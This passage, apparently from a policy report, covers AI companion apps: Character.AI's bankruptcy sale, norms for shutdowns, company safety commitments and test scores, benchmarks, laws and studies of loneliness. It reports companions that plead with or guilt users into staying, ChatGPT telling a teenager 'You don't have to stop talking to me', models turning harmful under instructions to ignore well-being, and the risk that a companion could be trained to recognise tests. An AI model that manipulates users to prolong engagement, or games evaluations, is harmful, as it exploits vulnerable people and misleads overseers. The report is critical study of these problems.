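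Smirks and Pangs won the auction. On 2 December the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) put the winning bid at over $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration", and confirmed Disney's licence at $20 million. Press reports give $24.7 million for the platform because they count only the cash, as The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) shows. The company says the buyer will keep the platform running and receive adults' chats so that people can still use them, but will receive no data from under-18 accounts.

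As of 5 December the court had not approved either deal. It has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete both sales around the end of the month. Character.AI said it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, so the cash price equals about three months of losses. A new owner would probably have to cut costs or earn more from users, and either could bring another disruption.

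### Requirements for changes and endings

The requirements below draw on these cases. The 30-day and 90-day periods are judgement calls, since none of these studies compared lengths of notice.

| Norm | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Give notice | Except in an emergency, the company tells users what will change, when and why, at least 30 days ahead | A sample of users can explain the change |
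| Change gradually | Old and new versions run side by side until a fixed date | Long-term users compare unlabelled replies |
| Let memories leave | Users can export chats, memory notes and the persona description until 90 days after closure | Testers rebuild a companion from the export alone |
| Plan the ending | Users can choose a final conversation, in which the companion never pleads or describes itself as dying | Raters judge scripted final goodbyes |
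| Protect intimate data in a sale | A buyer can read a user's chats only if that user agrees | An auditor compares the buyer's access with users' consents |

To compare versions, the team could show each user one reply from the old model and one from the new, and ask which sounds like their companion. If users can't tell the difference, about half will pick the old model. If the true rate is 60%, a test with 200 users has roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. When a companion is shutting down, a fixed end date matters because people who are unsure whether a loss is final tend to keep trying to reverse it.

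A company that runs out of money may be unable to build an export tool or keep servers running, so companies should build the tool before launch and set money aside for closure. After losing its funding, the maker of Moxie, a robot for young children, introduced OpenMoxie, a community project meant to preserve the robot's basic functions.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues have sketched a planned ending in which the companion is a cloud that will eventually disperse. After an anxious user contacts a friend, the app invites the user to consider ending the connection with the companion and reviews what they have learned. The sketches do not show how users would respond. A companion that suggests parting could also feel like the rejecting companion in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, so it seems safer to let the user raise the subject.

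When a company sells a companion app, transferring users' chats keeps their companions available but gives private conversations to a firm they never chose. The seller can ask each user for consent, but some won't answer. For those users, it could transfer an encrypted archive that the buyer cannot open until the user returns and agrees, and delete it after a set period. This would not cover models already trained on the chats. Jones argues that the court should pause the sale of Character.AI's data and models until it knows how the company built them.

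### Safety fixes and the risk of deeper attachment

Safety or compliance was a reported reason for half of the 30 disruptions, so a strict rule against disruption would also protect harmful behaviour. If a companion is encouraging self-harm, the company should fix it at once, explain the change the same day and offer support afterwards. Distress alone does not show that a fix was wrong. Some users called Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors "absolute hell", but their distress has to be weighed against the harm the ban prevents.

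A company can still choose a narrower fix. Italy's regulator was worried about minors, yet Replika removed erotic role-play for adults as well. The company could also have explained the new limit outside the role-play and kept the companion affectionate in other ways, so that the safety rule did not feel like rejection by a partner.

Making losses easier risks strengthening or prolonging users' attachment. A company that promises to preserve a companion forever gives people a reason to invest more in the companion, and may advertise permanence to attract them. Exports let users leave a company but may keep them attached to the companion. Yuan and colleagues found that people who moved their companions often came to depend on another provider. But withholding help would punish people who are already attached, and would do little to deter those who never meant to form a bond.

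Companies should help users keep their records and choose how to say goodbye, without promising that the companion will always exist. Whether this help prolongs attachment is unknown, but a company could test it when it retires a model. It could let all users export their records, offer a guided farewell to a randomly chosen half, and ask both groups six months later about their mood, their use of other companions and their contact with people.

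## Company rules, independent tests and legal duties

Most users cannot see how a company trains its companion or which metrics it tries to raise, so they depend on company promises, independent tests and the law. Several large companies now promise not to encourage emotional dependence, but few publish measurements of it. Most of the laws passed so far cover notices, crisis responses and children's access, and leave companies free to train their companions to maximise use.

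### What companies promise

A principle describes how a chatbot should behave, a feature is something built into the product, and a measured result shows how often a behaviour occurred in a test. Companies often announce all three together, but only a measured result shows whether a principle has changed the product.

| Company | Commitment | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT should not claim consciousness or feelings for users under 18 | Principle |
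| OpenAI | Age prediction, parental alerts and break reminders | Feature |
| OpenAI | Share of test replies that follow its rules on emotional reliance | Measured result |
| Anthropic | Claude should not foster reliance that users would reject on reflection | Principle |
| Anthropic | Share of test conversations about suicide that Claude handles appropriately | Measured result |
| Google | A block on simulating intimacy or expressing needs to minors | Feature |
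| Meta | Parents can block AI characters and see what topics teenagers discuss | Feature |
| Character.AI | No open-ended chat for under-18s | Feature |

Since October 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, has included a rule that the assistant should support people's ties to the wider world, even if they see it as a companion. The rules for under-18s are stricter, according to *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), an audit by Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that rates technology for families. ChatGPT should avoid calling itself a teenager's friend unprompted, and should not imply that it has a body.

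Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026. In it, Anthropic says it wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friend adds something to their lives. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may give it but should help the person find other support too. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of longer test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1. That result concerns crisis responses, so it does not show how well Claude follows the guidance on reliance.

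Character.AI's ban is the most drastic of these features. Minors' accounts also run on a separate, more conservative model, according to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature. But the company adopted the restrictions voluntarily. In the bankruptcy case, 40 attorneys general warned that users could get around them and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *ATTORNEY GENERAL RAOUL SEEKS CONSUMER PROTECTIONS IN CHARACTER.AI BANKRUPTCY* (2026).

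A company's public commitments can also differ from the rules its staff follow. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the guidelines were genuine and removed the passage.

### OpenAI's scores for emotional reliance

In October 2025, OpenAI introduced a test of emotional reliance in which language models grade ChatGPT's replies against the company's own policies on unhealthy dependence and attachment. An updated GPT-5 complied 97% of the time, up from 50% for the previous version, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If that share still holds, it amounts to 1.5 million of the billion people who now use ChatGPT each week.

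A harder version of the test simulates long conversations with a user who adapts to ChatGPT's replies and tries to draw out bad ones. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on models released that August, 96.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies complied with the rules on emotional reliance, compared with 98.9% for the model it replaced. OpenAI describes the two as comparable because the difference was not statistically significant, but Sol's share of failing replies was more than three times as high (3.9% against 1.1%).

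Scores like these are for single replies, but a conversation contains many. If failures were independent, a conversation with 20 replies would have a 20% chance of including at least one failure with the old model and a 55% chance with the new one. The real chances are likely to be lower because failures probably cluster in certain conversations. Ordinary users are also much less adversarial than simulated ones.

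GPT-5.6 Sol also did significantly worse on self-harm in OpenAI's offline tests, where compliance fell from 96.7% to 90.1%. OpenAI released it after live experiments showed no increase in undesirable responses on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. OpenAI says live measurements show how common a problem is, while its offline tests are closer to the worst case. Outsiders can't verify either set of results because OpenAI writes the policy, chooses the conversations and runs the grader.

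The August report included OpenAI's first dedicated tests for under-18s. GPT-5.6 Sol met the stricter standard for emotional reliance in 92.1% of difficult cases, about the same as earlier models. OpenAI continued this testing in October in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). It also says that GPT-6 Astra applies its limits for under-18s more consistently.

### Benchmarks for companion-like behaviour

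Independent benchmarks let researchers compare companies by the same standard. INTIMA, a benchmark from the AI company Hugging Face, has 368 prompts covering 31 behaviours found in Reddit posts about AI companions. It classifies each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining a boundary or doing neither. Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4 all reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries. A kind reply to a lonely person can reinforce companionship without harming anyone, so these results are not failure rates.

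HumaneBench, published in November 2025 by the group Building Humane Technology, tests models on about 800 scenarios, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight. The group tested each model with its default settings, then told it to prioritise well-being, and separately told it to disregard well-being. Models did better when told to prioritise well-being, but most became actively harmful when told to disregard it. This matters for companion apps because many add their own instructions to another company's model.

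Both benchmarks tested models from 2025, so their rankings are out of date, but their designs are still useful. A companion team could run either one on its finished product, including the persona.

### Researchers posing as teenagers

Common Sense Media tests products by opening accounts and writing as young people do. In November 2025, working with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab, Common Sense Media (2025) found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide but still failed to recognise other common mental health conditions in teenagers. Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute* rates Claude as a moderate risk, ChatGPT 5 as high and Grok as unacceptable. The institute takes money from both industry and philanthropy.

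Its most detailed test of companion-like behaviour covers ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections that OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026. OpenAI said they would reduce friend-like behaviour. Testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after, from accounts registered mostly to users aged 13 to 17. Most replies to the 168 prompts about relationships and development were functionally the same after the launch as before.

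Some of these replies are trivial, such as ChatGPT giving its favourite colour as "Probably deep blue", which few teenagers would take as a sign of consciousness. A more serious example came when a tester wrote that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much. ChatGPT acknowledged the concern but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when the risk came from another person, such as a stranger online, but rarely when the risk was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT. It mostly refused romantic and sexual role-play, although it still answered as a partner to indirect lines such as "Are you cheating on me?"

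Results on the crisis prompts were mixed. Child psychiatrists had judged that responses to 201 of the prompts should include a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a professional.

| Share of replies to these prompts that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Offered any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Encouraged telling a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

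Common Sense Media stresses that ChatGPT for Teens missed more than one in four warranted referrals. The miss rate was only three points lower before the launch, and a difference that small could easily be chance. The fall in hotline referrals is harder to attribute to chance, especially for depression, where they dropped from 63% of replies to 3%. ChatGPT also nearly stopped asking questions to check whether teenagers were safe, though it still invited some of them to keep talking.

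The protections were unreliable and easy to avoid. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can be sent, but some of the test accounts had been linked for at least that long. On accounts registered to 19-year-olds, testers sent about 1,000 prompts over a week, in which they mentioned middle school and gave their age as 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age but never switched on the teenage protections.

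It is uncertain whether the launch caused any of the changes. Common Sense Media notes that a model update could also explain them, and OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's everyday model on 6 August, during the "before" period. The testers also did not calculate how often they agreed with one another. Neither problem affects the finding that friend-like replies persisted, because that finding depends on what ChatGPT wrote after the launch.

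### What simulated conversations miss

A simulated conversation can show whether a companion gives a harmful reply, but not how many fairly harmless replies affect someone over a year. A tester who plays a lonely teenager for an hour doesn't become attached to the chatbot, or lose sleep or time with friends because of it. Kirk and colleagues needed a month of daily conversations to see users' attachment grow while their enjoyment faded.

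The product may also treat long-standing users differently from new ones. Common Sense Media received its few parental alerts only on accounts that testers had used for weeks, so testing only new accounts would have missed them.

Users also change. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, use the term "emergent vulnerabilities" for weaknesses that develop through the interaction itself. Someone may start out with plenty of friends and become vulnerable only after months with a companion. A tester who uses a persona written as vulnerable from the start can learn how the companion treats vulnerable people, but not whether it makes people vulnerable.

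Companies could fill some of these gaps by giving independent researchers access to old accounts, with users' consent, and to the results of live experiments. JCOTS sees the lack of independent, verifiable safety testing as an obstacle to good policy.

### What the laws require of a design

The main legal duties require quite different things of a design team.

| Law | Main design requirement | In force |
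|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | Tell users they are talking to an AI, at the start and every three hours; make reasonable efforts to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts | Since November 2025 |
| California's SB 243 | Have a protocol on suicide and self-harm; for known minors, add a break reminder every three hours and block sexually explicit content | Since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | Avoid manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | Since February 2025 |
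| EU AI Act, transparency rule | Tell people they are dealing with an AI unless it is obvious | Since August 2026 |
| China's rules on human-like AI | In the draft: do not aim to replace social contact or induce dependence, and do not obstruct users who want to leave | Since July 2026 |
| Washington's HB 2225 | Do not use manipulative techniques to prolong minors' emotional relationships with a companion | From January 2027 |

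Under New York's AI companion law, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but users cannot sue, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. California lets people who have been harmed sue the company. It requires companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, according to Davis Polk's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws*. From July 2027, companies in California must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services.

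These reports will be hard to interpret. A company could have a high count because its companion detects danger well, because its users are in great distress, or because the companion gives out hotline numbers indiscriminately. ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of Common Sense Media's 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which called for one. Needless referrals like these would raise a company's annual count and make it look diligent.

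The EU's ban covers manipulation most directly, and it can apply to a technique's effect as well as its objective. But a regulator would have to show that significant harm occurred or was likely, which is difficult for a plea that keeps each user for an extra two minutes a night. The Act separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. A healthy adult who has gradually become dependent on a companion may fit none of those categories. Teo and colleagues argue more generally that the Act is poorly suited to harms that build up within a relationship.

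Unusually, China's approach addresses the purpose of the design. The draft rules that regulators published in December 2025 also required a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use. If the final rules and their enforcement follow the draft, a duty not to obstruct users who want to leave would cover many of the farewell tactics in De Freitas and colleagues' audit.

By the end of July 2026, 16 US states had passed chatbot laws, according to JCOTS. Several follow SB 243, and ten of the laws passed this year include specific provisions for minors. JCOTS attributes this focus partly to a White House order that discouraged states from regulating AI heavily but exempted child safety. Washington's law comes closest to a rule about goodbyes, because it classifies simulating loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a minor wants to leave as a manipulative technique.

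Congress had passed no chatbot law by August, but the House had approved the KIDS Act, which would require AI notices, crisis resources and break reminders for minors. Another proposal, the GUARD Act, would ban minors from using AI companions.

### Enforcement and lawsuits

Regulators and courts have so far relied more on older laws than on the new ones. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that Italy fined Replika €5 million under data protection law, partly over its age checks, and that companies have settled five wrongful-death cases. The settlements ended those cases without a court deciding whether the product's design caused the death.

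In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into AI companions. It voted 3–0 to order seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and xAI, to explain how they test for harm, use personal information and make money from users' engagement. The FTC's *ORDER TO FILE A SPECIAL REPORT* (2025) gave each company 45 days to respond. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so they are not accusations of lawbreaking.

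Miller and Swift (2026) report in *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says* that the FTC had still not published its findings in June 2026, when its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said they would also guide enforcement. No report seems to have appeared since. The inquiry could be important because it covers revenue and engagement, on which outside researchers lack records. In October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in a separate investigation into possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

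State attorneys general have sued over design more directly. On 14 October 2026, eight states filed coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. They allege that the company made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous advice, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI responded that it has built age-specific protections that many competitors lack. Kentucky accuses Character.AI of using addictive design to hook minors, and Pennsylvania objects to a character that presented itself as a psychiatrist. The companies have yet to answer most of these allegations at trial.

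The eight states accuse OpenAI of unfair and deceptive trade practices, including marketing ChatGPT as safe (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Under this approach, a company's published principles could become evidence against it. If a company advertises that its chatbot does not encourage dependence but its own tests show that it does, a state can argue that the company misled customers, even where no law regulates dependence. A drawback is that companies could respond by promising less.

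Courts have held social media companies responsible on similar grounds. JCOTS cites a $375 million verdict in New Mexico against Meta for misleading the public about safety, and a California case in which Meta and YouTube were found liable for addictive design. These cases concern social media rather than AI companions, but they show juries will sometimes treat design as a cause of harm.

### How far the duties reach the incentive to maximise use

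A company could meet every duty in SB 243 and still choose its companion's replies with a model that predicts whether the user will keep talking. The required notice, protocol and break reminder do not change what the company trains the companion to do. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging more use, but legislators removed that provision. JCOTS reports that many advocacy groups withdrew their support after the industry obtained changes to the bill.

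The penalties are also small for a successful company. New York's maximum of $15,000 a day comes to about $5.5 million a year, roughly 5% of Chai's reported annual revenue. A company might accept that cost if complying would lose it more than that in revenue from users who leave, although lawsuits and bad publicity would add to the cost.

A ban on minors removes the incentive to keep them talking only if the company knows which users are minors. Otherwise, a child who claims to be 19 counts towards engagement like any adult. Strict age checks would solve this problem, but everyone would lose some privacy.

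Rules against particular tactics make some ways of raising engagement illegal but leave companies free to find others. If a law banned pleas that make users feel guilty, for example, Chai's selection rule would choose cliffhangers instead. SB 796, a bill that Virginia's legislators are considering, targets dependence itself by requiring large operators to identify users who are becoming emotionally dependent and reduce the risk. This would address the problem most directly, but it would also require companies to monitor intimate conversations for signs of attachment. A company that can identify its most dependent users could use the same information to keep them as users.

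No law in the table requires a company to disclose which metrics it trains on or uses to choose between versions. Such a duty would be fairly easy to meet and would let a regulator ask why a company tracks users' daily minutes but not their loneliness.

### Paternalism and compliance on paper

The case for regulating design is that users cannot see why a companion pleads with them to stay, and they may be too attached to leave. A careful company may also lose customers to a less careful one unless the same rules bind both. JCOTS recommends targeting design features instead of content. For example, a rule could forbid companions from making users feel guilty for saying goodbye, while leaving users free to discuss sex, grief or politics. Such a rule can also protect adults without anyone having to prove their age.

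Critics reply that adults should be free to choose their relationships, including unwise ones. Teo and colleagues point out that people attribute human qualities to chatbots whatever the design, that companionship depends on some of those qualities, and that most documented interactions have not been harmful. In the United States, the First Amendment protects a right to listen as well as to speak, and courts may decide that it limits what a state can forbid a chatbot to write. Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that age verification and blanket bans did not work for social media, and that differing state laws will burden companies without protecting children. Ambrose prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms.

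Paternalism is a strong objection to rules that limit how warm a companion may be or how long an adult may talk to it. It is a much weaker objection to a rule that stops companions from pleading with users to stay, because a user who has said good night has already chosen to leave, and the rule protects that choice. JCOTS suggests protective defaults that users can change, which would let an adult ask for a possessive vampire character without making possessiveness the default for everyone else.

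The harder problem is that companies can comply on paper while changing little in practice. Laws use terms such as "reasonable efforts", and JCOTS notes that no technical agency exists to define them and that attorneys general have few staff to spare. ChatGPT for Teens shows how a feature can exist but do little. Parents can set hours when chats open in a tutoring mode, but a teenager can leave that mode by deleting a short prefix from a message. In nearly 2,000 prompts, testers saw two break reminders, both in single chats of more than 150 messages, and none in three-hour sessions split across several chats. A three-hour rule for break reminders would fail in the same way if a company counted each chat separately.

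Parental controls, which Ambrose favours, are open to the same criticism. They also work only if parents know about them and teenagers agree to link their accounts.

Legislators could make it harder for companies to comply only on paper by specifying a required result and a test for it. A law might require a companion to let users leave without pressure in at least 99.9% of farewells, and have outside testers check this on accounts of different ages. The regulator would have to keep the test scripts secret and change them often, because a company that knew the test could train its companion to recognise it.

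## Whether companions leave people better off

An AI companion can let users leave without pressure and respond well in a crisis, yet still not improve their lives. To find out whether it helps, researchers must compare people who use one with similar people who don't, or follow users over time. The results so far depend heavily on how long a study lasted and what the comparison group was doing.

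### Relief after a conversation

The shortest randomised experiments favour companions. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues (2024) had people spend 15 minutes talking to a companion, talking to a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing, and rate their loneliness out of 100 before and afterwards. Loneliness fell by 6.8 points among those who talked to the companion and 7.1 among those who talked to a stranger, and rose by 4.9 among those who did nothing.

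Loneliness also fell by 3.1 points in the YouTube group, just short of statistical significance. The researchers conclude that only human contact matched the companion, but a significant fall in one group and a nonsignificant one in another do not show that the two falls differ. The groups were also small, with 37 to 58 people in each.

In a later experiment in the same paper, the researchers asked 713 people about loneliness only after a fifteen-minute chat, so that the question could not prime them. Those who had talked to the companion averaged 25.6 for loneliness, against 36.9 for people given a chatbot that would help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Most of the difference probably comes from the companion reducing loneliness rather than the limited chatbot increasing it, since that chatbot barely changed people's loneliness in a similar experiment.

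The relief from chatting does not seem to build up from day to day. For a week, 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day, while 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. Loneliness averaged 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after it. The control group also became less lonely over the week, which the researchers suggest may be because a daily check-in can feel caring. Companion users' scores after chatting were 4.2 points below the control group's on both the second day and the fifth.

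Each chat lowered users' loneliness by six points, but over the week their scores fell by only roughly a point a day, about as fast as the control group's, so most of the relief must have worn off before the next chat. A companion that reliably makes someone feel better for an evening is still worth something, but these experiments do not show that it makes the person less lonely in general.

### Several weeks with a companion

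University students benefited more from texting a stranger for two weeks than from texting a chatbot. Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, randomly assigned 296 first-term students to one of three daily activities: texting another first-year student they didn't know, texting a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing a sentence in a journal. Both texting groups averaged eight to ten messages a day, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*.

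Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that the chatbot, Sam, reduced loneliness no more than journaling did, although students felt less negative after talking to it.

Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to return a person's empathy. The pairs were also the most likely to keep up the routine after the study ended. Li suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it to feel that they matter. A simpler explanation is that another first-year student can become a friend. If so, the trial compared a chatbot with a chance to make a friend, which is a demanding but fair comparison for people who have the choice.

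With about 99 students in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it may have missed a modest benefit from Sam. The researchers point out that students have many opportunities to socialise, and that a companion might do more for isolated people, such as some older adults.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika, a commercial companion, or playing word games such as Wordle. Of these, 155 finished. Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or how people thought the activity had affected their relationships. This trial was even smaller than Li's, so it rules out a large average effect but not a small one.

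Replika users reported a stronger wish for company, support and someone to talk to after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two, but there was no significant difference by the end of the third week. The chats may have made people want company more, or they may have left a need unmet. The trial doesn't show which, and the two explanations have opposite implications for design.

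Participants' own judgements were a poor guide to how Replika had affected their social lives. Those who saw it as more humanlike were much more likely to say it had helped, with a correlation of 0.71 by the last day. But they scored no higher than other users on a separate 18-item scale of social health. If a company asks users whether its companion has improved their relationships, the most positive answers may therefore come from those who see it as most humanlike.

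What people talk about may matter too. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants assigned to discuss emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to discuss politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with another 1,506 people who had only one conversation, those who discussed politics for a month had better emotional health, by 0.09 standard deviations, while those who discussed emotional topics were no different. Kirk and colleagues see this as a missed opportunity more than a direct harm. However, they didn't randomly assign people to have one conversation or a month of them. It would also be surprising if discussing politics with a chatbot improved emotional health, so this result needs repeating before anyone designs around it.

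### Apps built for well-being

In De Freitas and colleagues' audit, Flourish was the app that never tried to keep users from leaving. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, report a randomised trial that gave 486 students at three US colleges either the app for six weeks or a place on a waiting list. The app's chatbot, Sunnie, asks users how they feel, chats briefly and suggests an activity, such as journaling or complimenting someone. Its makers want it to lead users to act and to have contact with other people.

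The researchers asked students to use Flourish twice a week, and the students averaged 3.5 days a week. By the sixth week, their positive feelings were 0.33 standard deviations above the control group's. Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, but slightly faster among Flourish users, whose sense of belonging also grew. An index of flourishing that covers meaning, engagement, relationships and self-acceptance fell slightly in the control group and held steady among users. Depression, anxiety, stress and negative feelings showed no significant change.

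These gains are small, and the evidence for them is somewhat weak. Six of the 12 main outcomes improved significantly more over time in the Flourish group, but all six p-values lie between 0.02 and 0.05. None of those trends would remain significant after a standard correction for testing 12 outcomes, although the evidence for a difference in positive feelings at week six is stronger (p = 0.002). All six trends favour the app, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but they aren't independent evidence, because a student in a good mood will probably answer several scales more favourably.

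A bigger problem is that the control group had no assigned activity. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that students who knew they had been given a well-being app may have expected to feel better and answered accordingly. Two of the researchers work for Flourish and sit on its board. Colleagues with no declared conflict of interest ran the recruitment and data collection, which helps guard against bias, but they could not keep students from knowing which group they were in.

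Flourish also rewards use with streaks and badges. Streaks seem to conflict with a norm against pressing users to return, because someone who skips a day loses the streak. Cachia and colleagues attribute students' extra use to the app's "intrinsic appeal", which is hard to establish when the app rewards use. Every user received the same features, so the trial cannot show whether streaks helped students build a good habit or merely got them to open the app on more days.

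Flourish Science has registered a larger trial, the *Study of Student Flourishing*, with an estimated 2,500 students in three groups. One group uses the app alone, one uses it with a friend or relative as a "buddy", and one receives information about outside mental health resources. In early 2026 the registry listed the trial as enrolling and gave no results. No group gets a buddy without the app, so if students with buddies do best, the trial can't rule out that the buddies alone are responsible. Li's results make that explanation quite plausible.

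The largest benefits come from a product that is less like a companion. *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) studied 1,964 Mexican women with mild to severe distress. Half received free access to Mindsurf, an app with a chatbot trained in cognitive behavioural therapy techniques. The company restricts the chatbot to conversations about mental health. Over six months, access improved mental health by 0.29 standard deviations, an effect the paper describes as comparable to that of psychotherapy or medication. Women with access were also 35% more likely to have attended psychotherapy in the previous month.

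They got these benefits even though most of them stopped using the app. In the first week 82% used it, but after six months fewer than 10% did, and total use averaged about four hours. When the researchers gave some women three more months of access, use rose by 39% but mental health didn't improve any further. Users had apparently learned habits, such as better sleep routines, that they could keep up alone. Mindsurf would be a failure if judged by retention, and the researchers note that a company that relies on subscriptions might capture only a fraction of the value such an app creates.

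Like Flourish's trial, Mindsurf's is weakened by a control group that only waited for access. Its participants were distressed women who wanted help with their mental health, and its results can't show that a friend-like companion would have the same effect.

### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can also take AI away from people who already use it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked more than 30 assistants, and the researchers checked ChatGPT accounts for messages sent on other devices.

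Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, enough to move a person of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. Two weeks after the experiment, when people could use AI again, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations. The two-week group also met more people in person and felt better supported. Mood and general well-being did not change significantly, and people spent no less time working.

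About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, a fifth had never used AI socially, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. They were not companion users in the ordinary sense, so the experiment bears more on whether AI displaces human contact than on companionship. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. But only 7.7% of those who described how their social lives had changed mentioned turning to people in this way, so displacement may not be the main explanation.

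People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from stopping, but those who used it for more minutes a day did not. The researchers suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years. If so, a cap on daily minutes may not address how established the routine has become.

Participants knew they had given up ChatGPT, so they may have made a point of seeing friends. More people also dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), although the estimates were similar when the researchers adjusted for this. Everyone in the study had agreed to stop for $40 a week. Someone in love with a companion would probably have refused, and might feel much lonelier without it.

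### Following companion users for a year

Trials lasting weeks cannot show the effects of years of companionship, and it would be hard to assign people to a relationship with a companion, so researchers have followed people who chose to use one. The main difficulty is reverse causation. If lonely people seek out chatbots, users will be lonelier than non-users even if chatbots do them no harm.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, tried to separate the two directions by surveying the same adults every four months. The study had 2,149 participants in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia, and between 26% and 30% used chatbots socially at any given time, as Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports. In simplified form, an analysis like this estimates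 two equations:

isolation later = a × isolation now + b × chatbot use now

chatbot use later = c × chatbot use now + d × isolation now

If d is positive, isolation tends to come before heavier use. If b is positive, heavier use tends to come before greater isolation, even among people who were equally isolated at the start.

Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated later used chatbots more, and that people who used chatbots more later felt more isolated. On a broader measure of social connection, they found only that people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains the difference by saying that feelings of isolation shift more easily than a settled sense of one's social life. That is reasonable, but the study also measured isolation with a single question, which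 makes a chance result more likely.

The timing does not prove that chatbots caused the change. A friendship that is slowly ending could lead someone to use a chatbot in March and feel more isolated in July. Folk and Dunn checked for major events such as moving house or a breakup, and these did not predict heavier chatbot use, but surveys miss many smaller troubles. They call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

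Zhang and colleagues tested whether chatbots displace time with people by following 439 of an original 1,182 Character.AI users for about a year. At the second survey, people who were more engaged with their chatbots spent less time with others in person. Each additional standard deviation in intensity of use went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and less time with people went with lower well-being. Multiplying these two associations gives an indirect association between intensity of use and well-being of about −0.02, which is very small.

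This year-long study is weaker evidence for displacement than its length suggests. Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only in the second survey, along with current chatbot use and well-being, so the order of events is unknown. Someone whose friends have moved away, for example, may have more time for a chatbot. Engagement at the start also did not directly predict well-being a year later.

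Nearly 63% of participants did not return, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform. The heaviest chatbot users at the start were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but no correction can show what happened to the missing heavy users, whose data might have changed the result in either direction.

### Who gains and who loses

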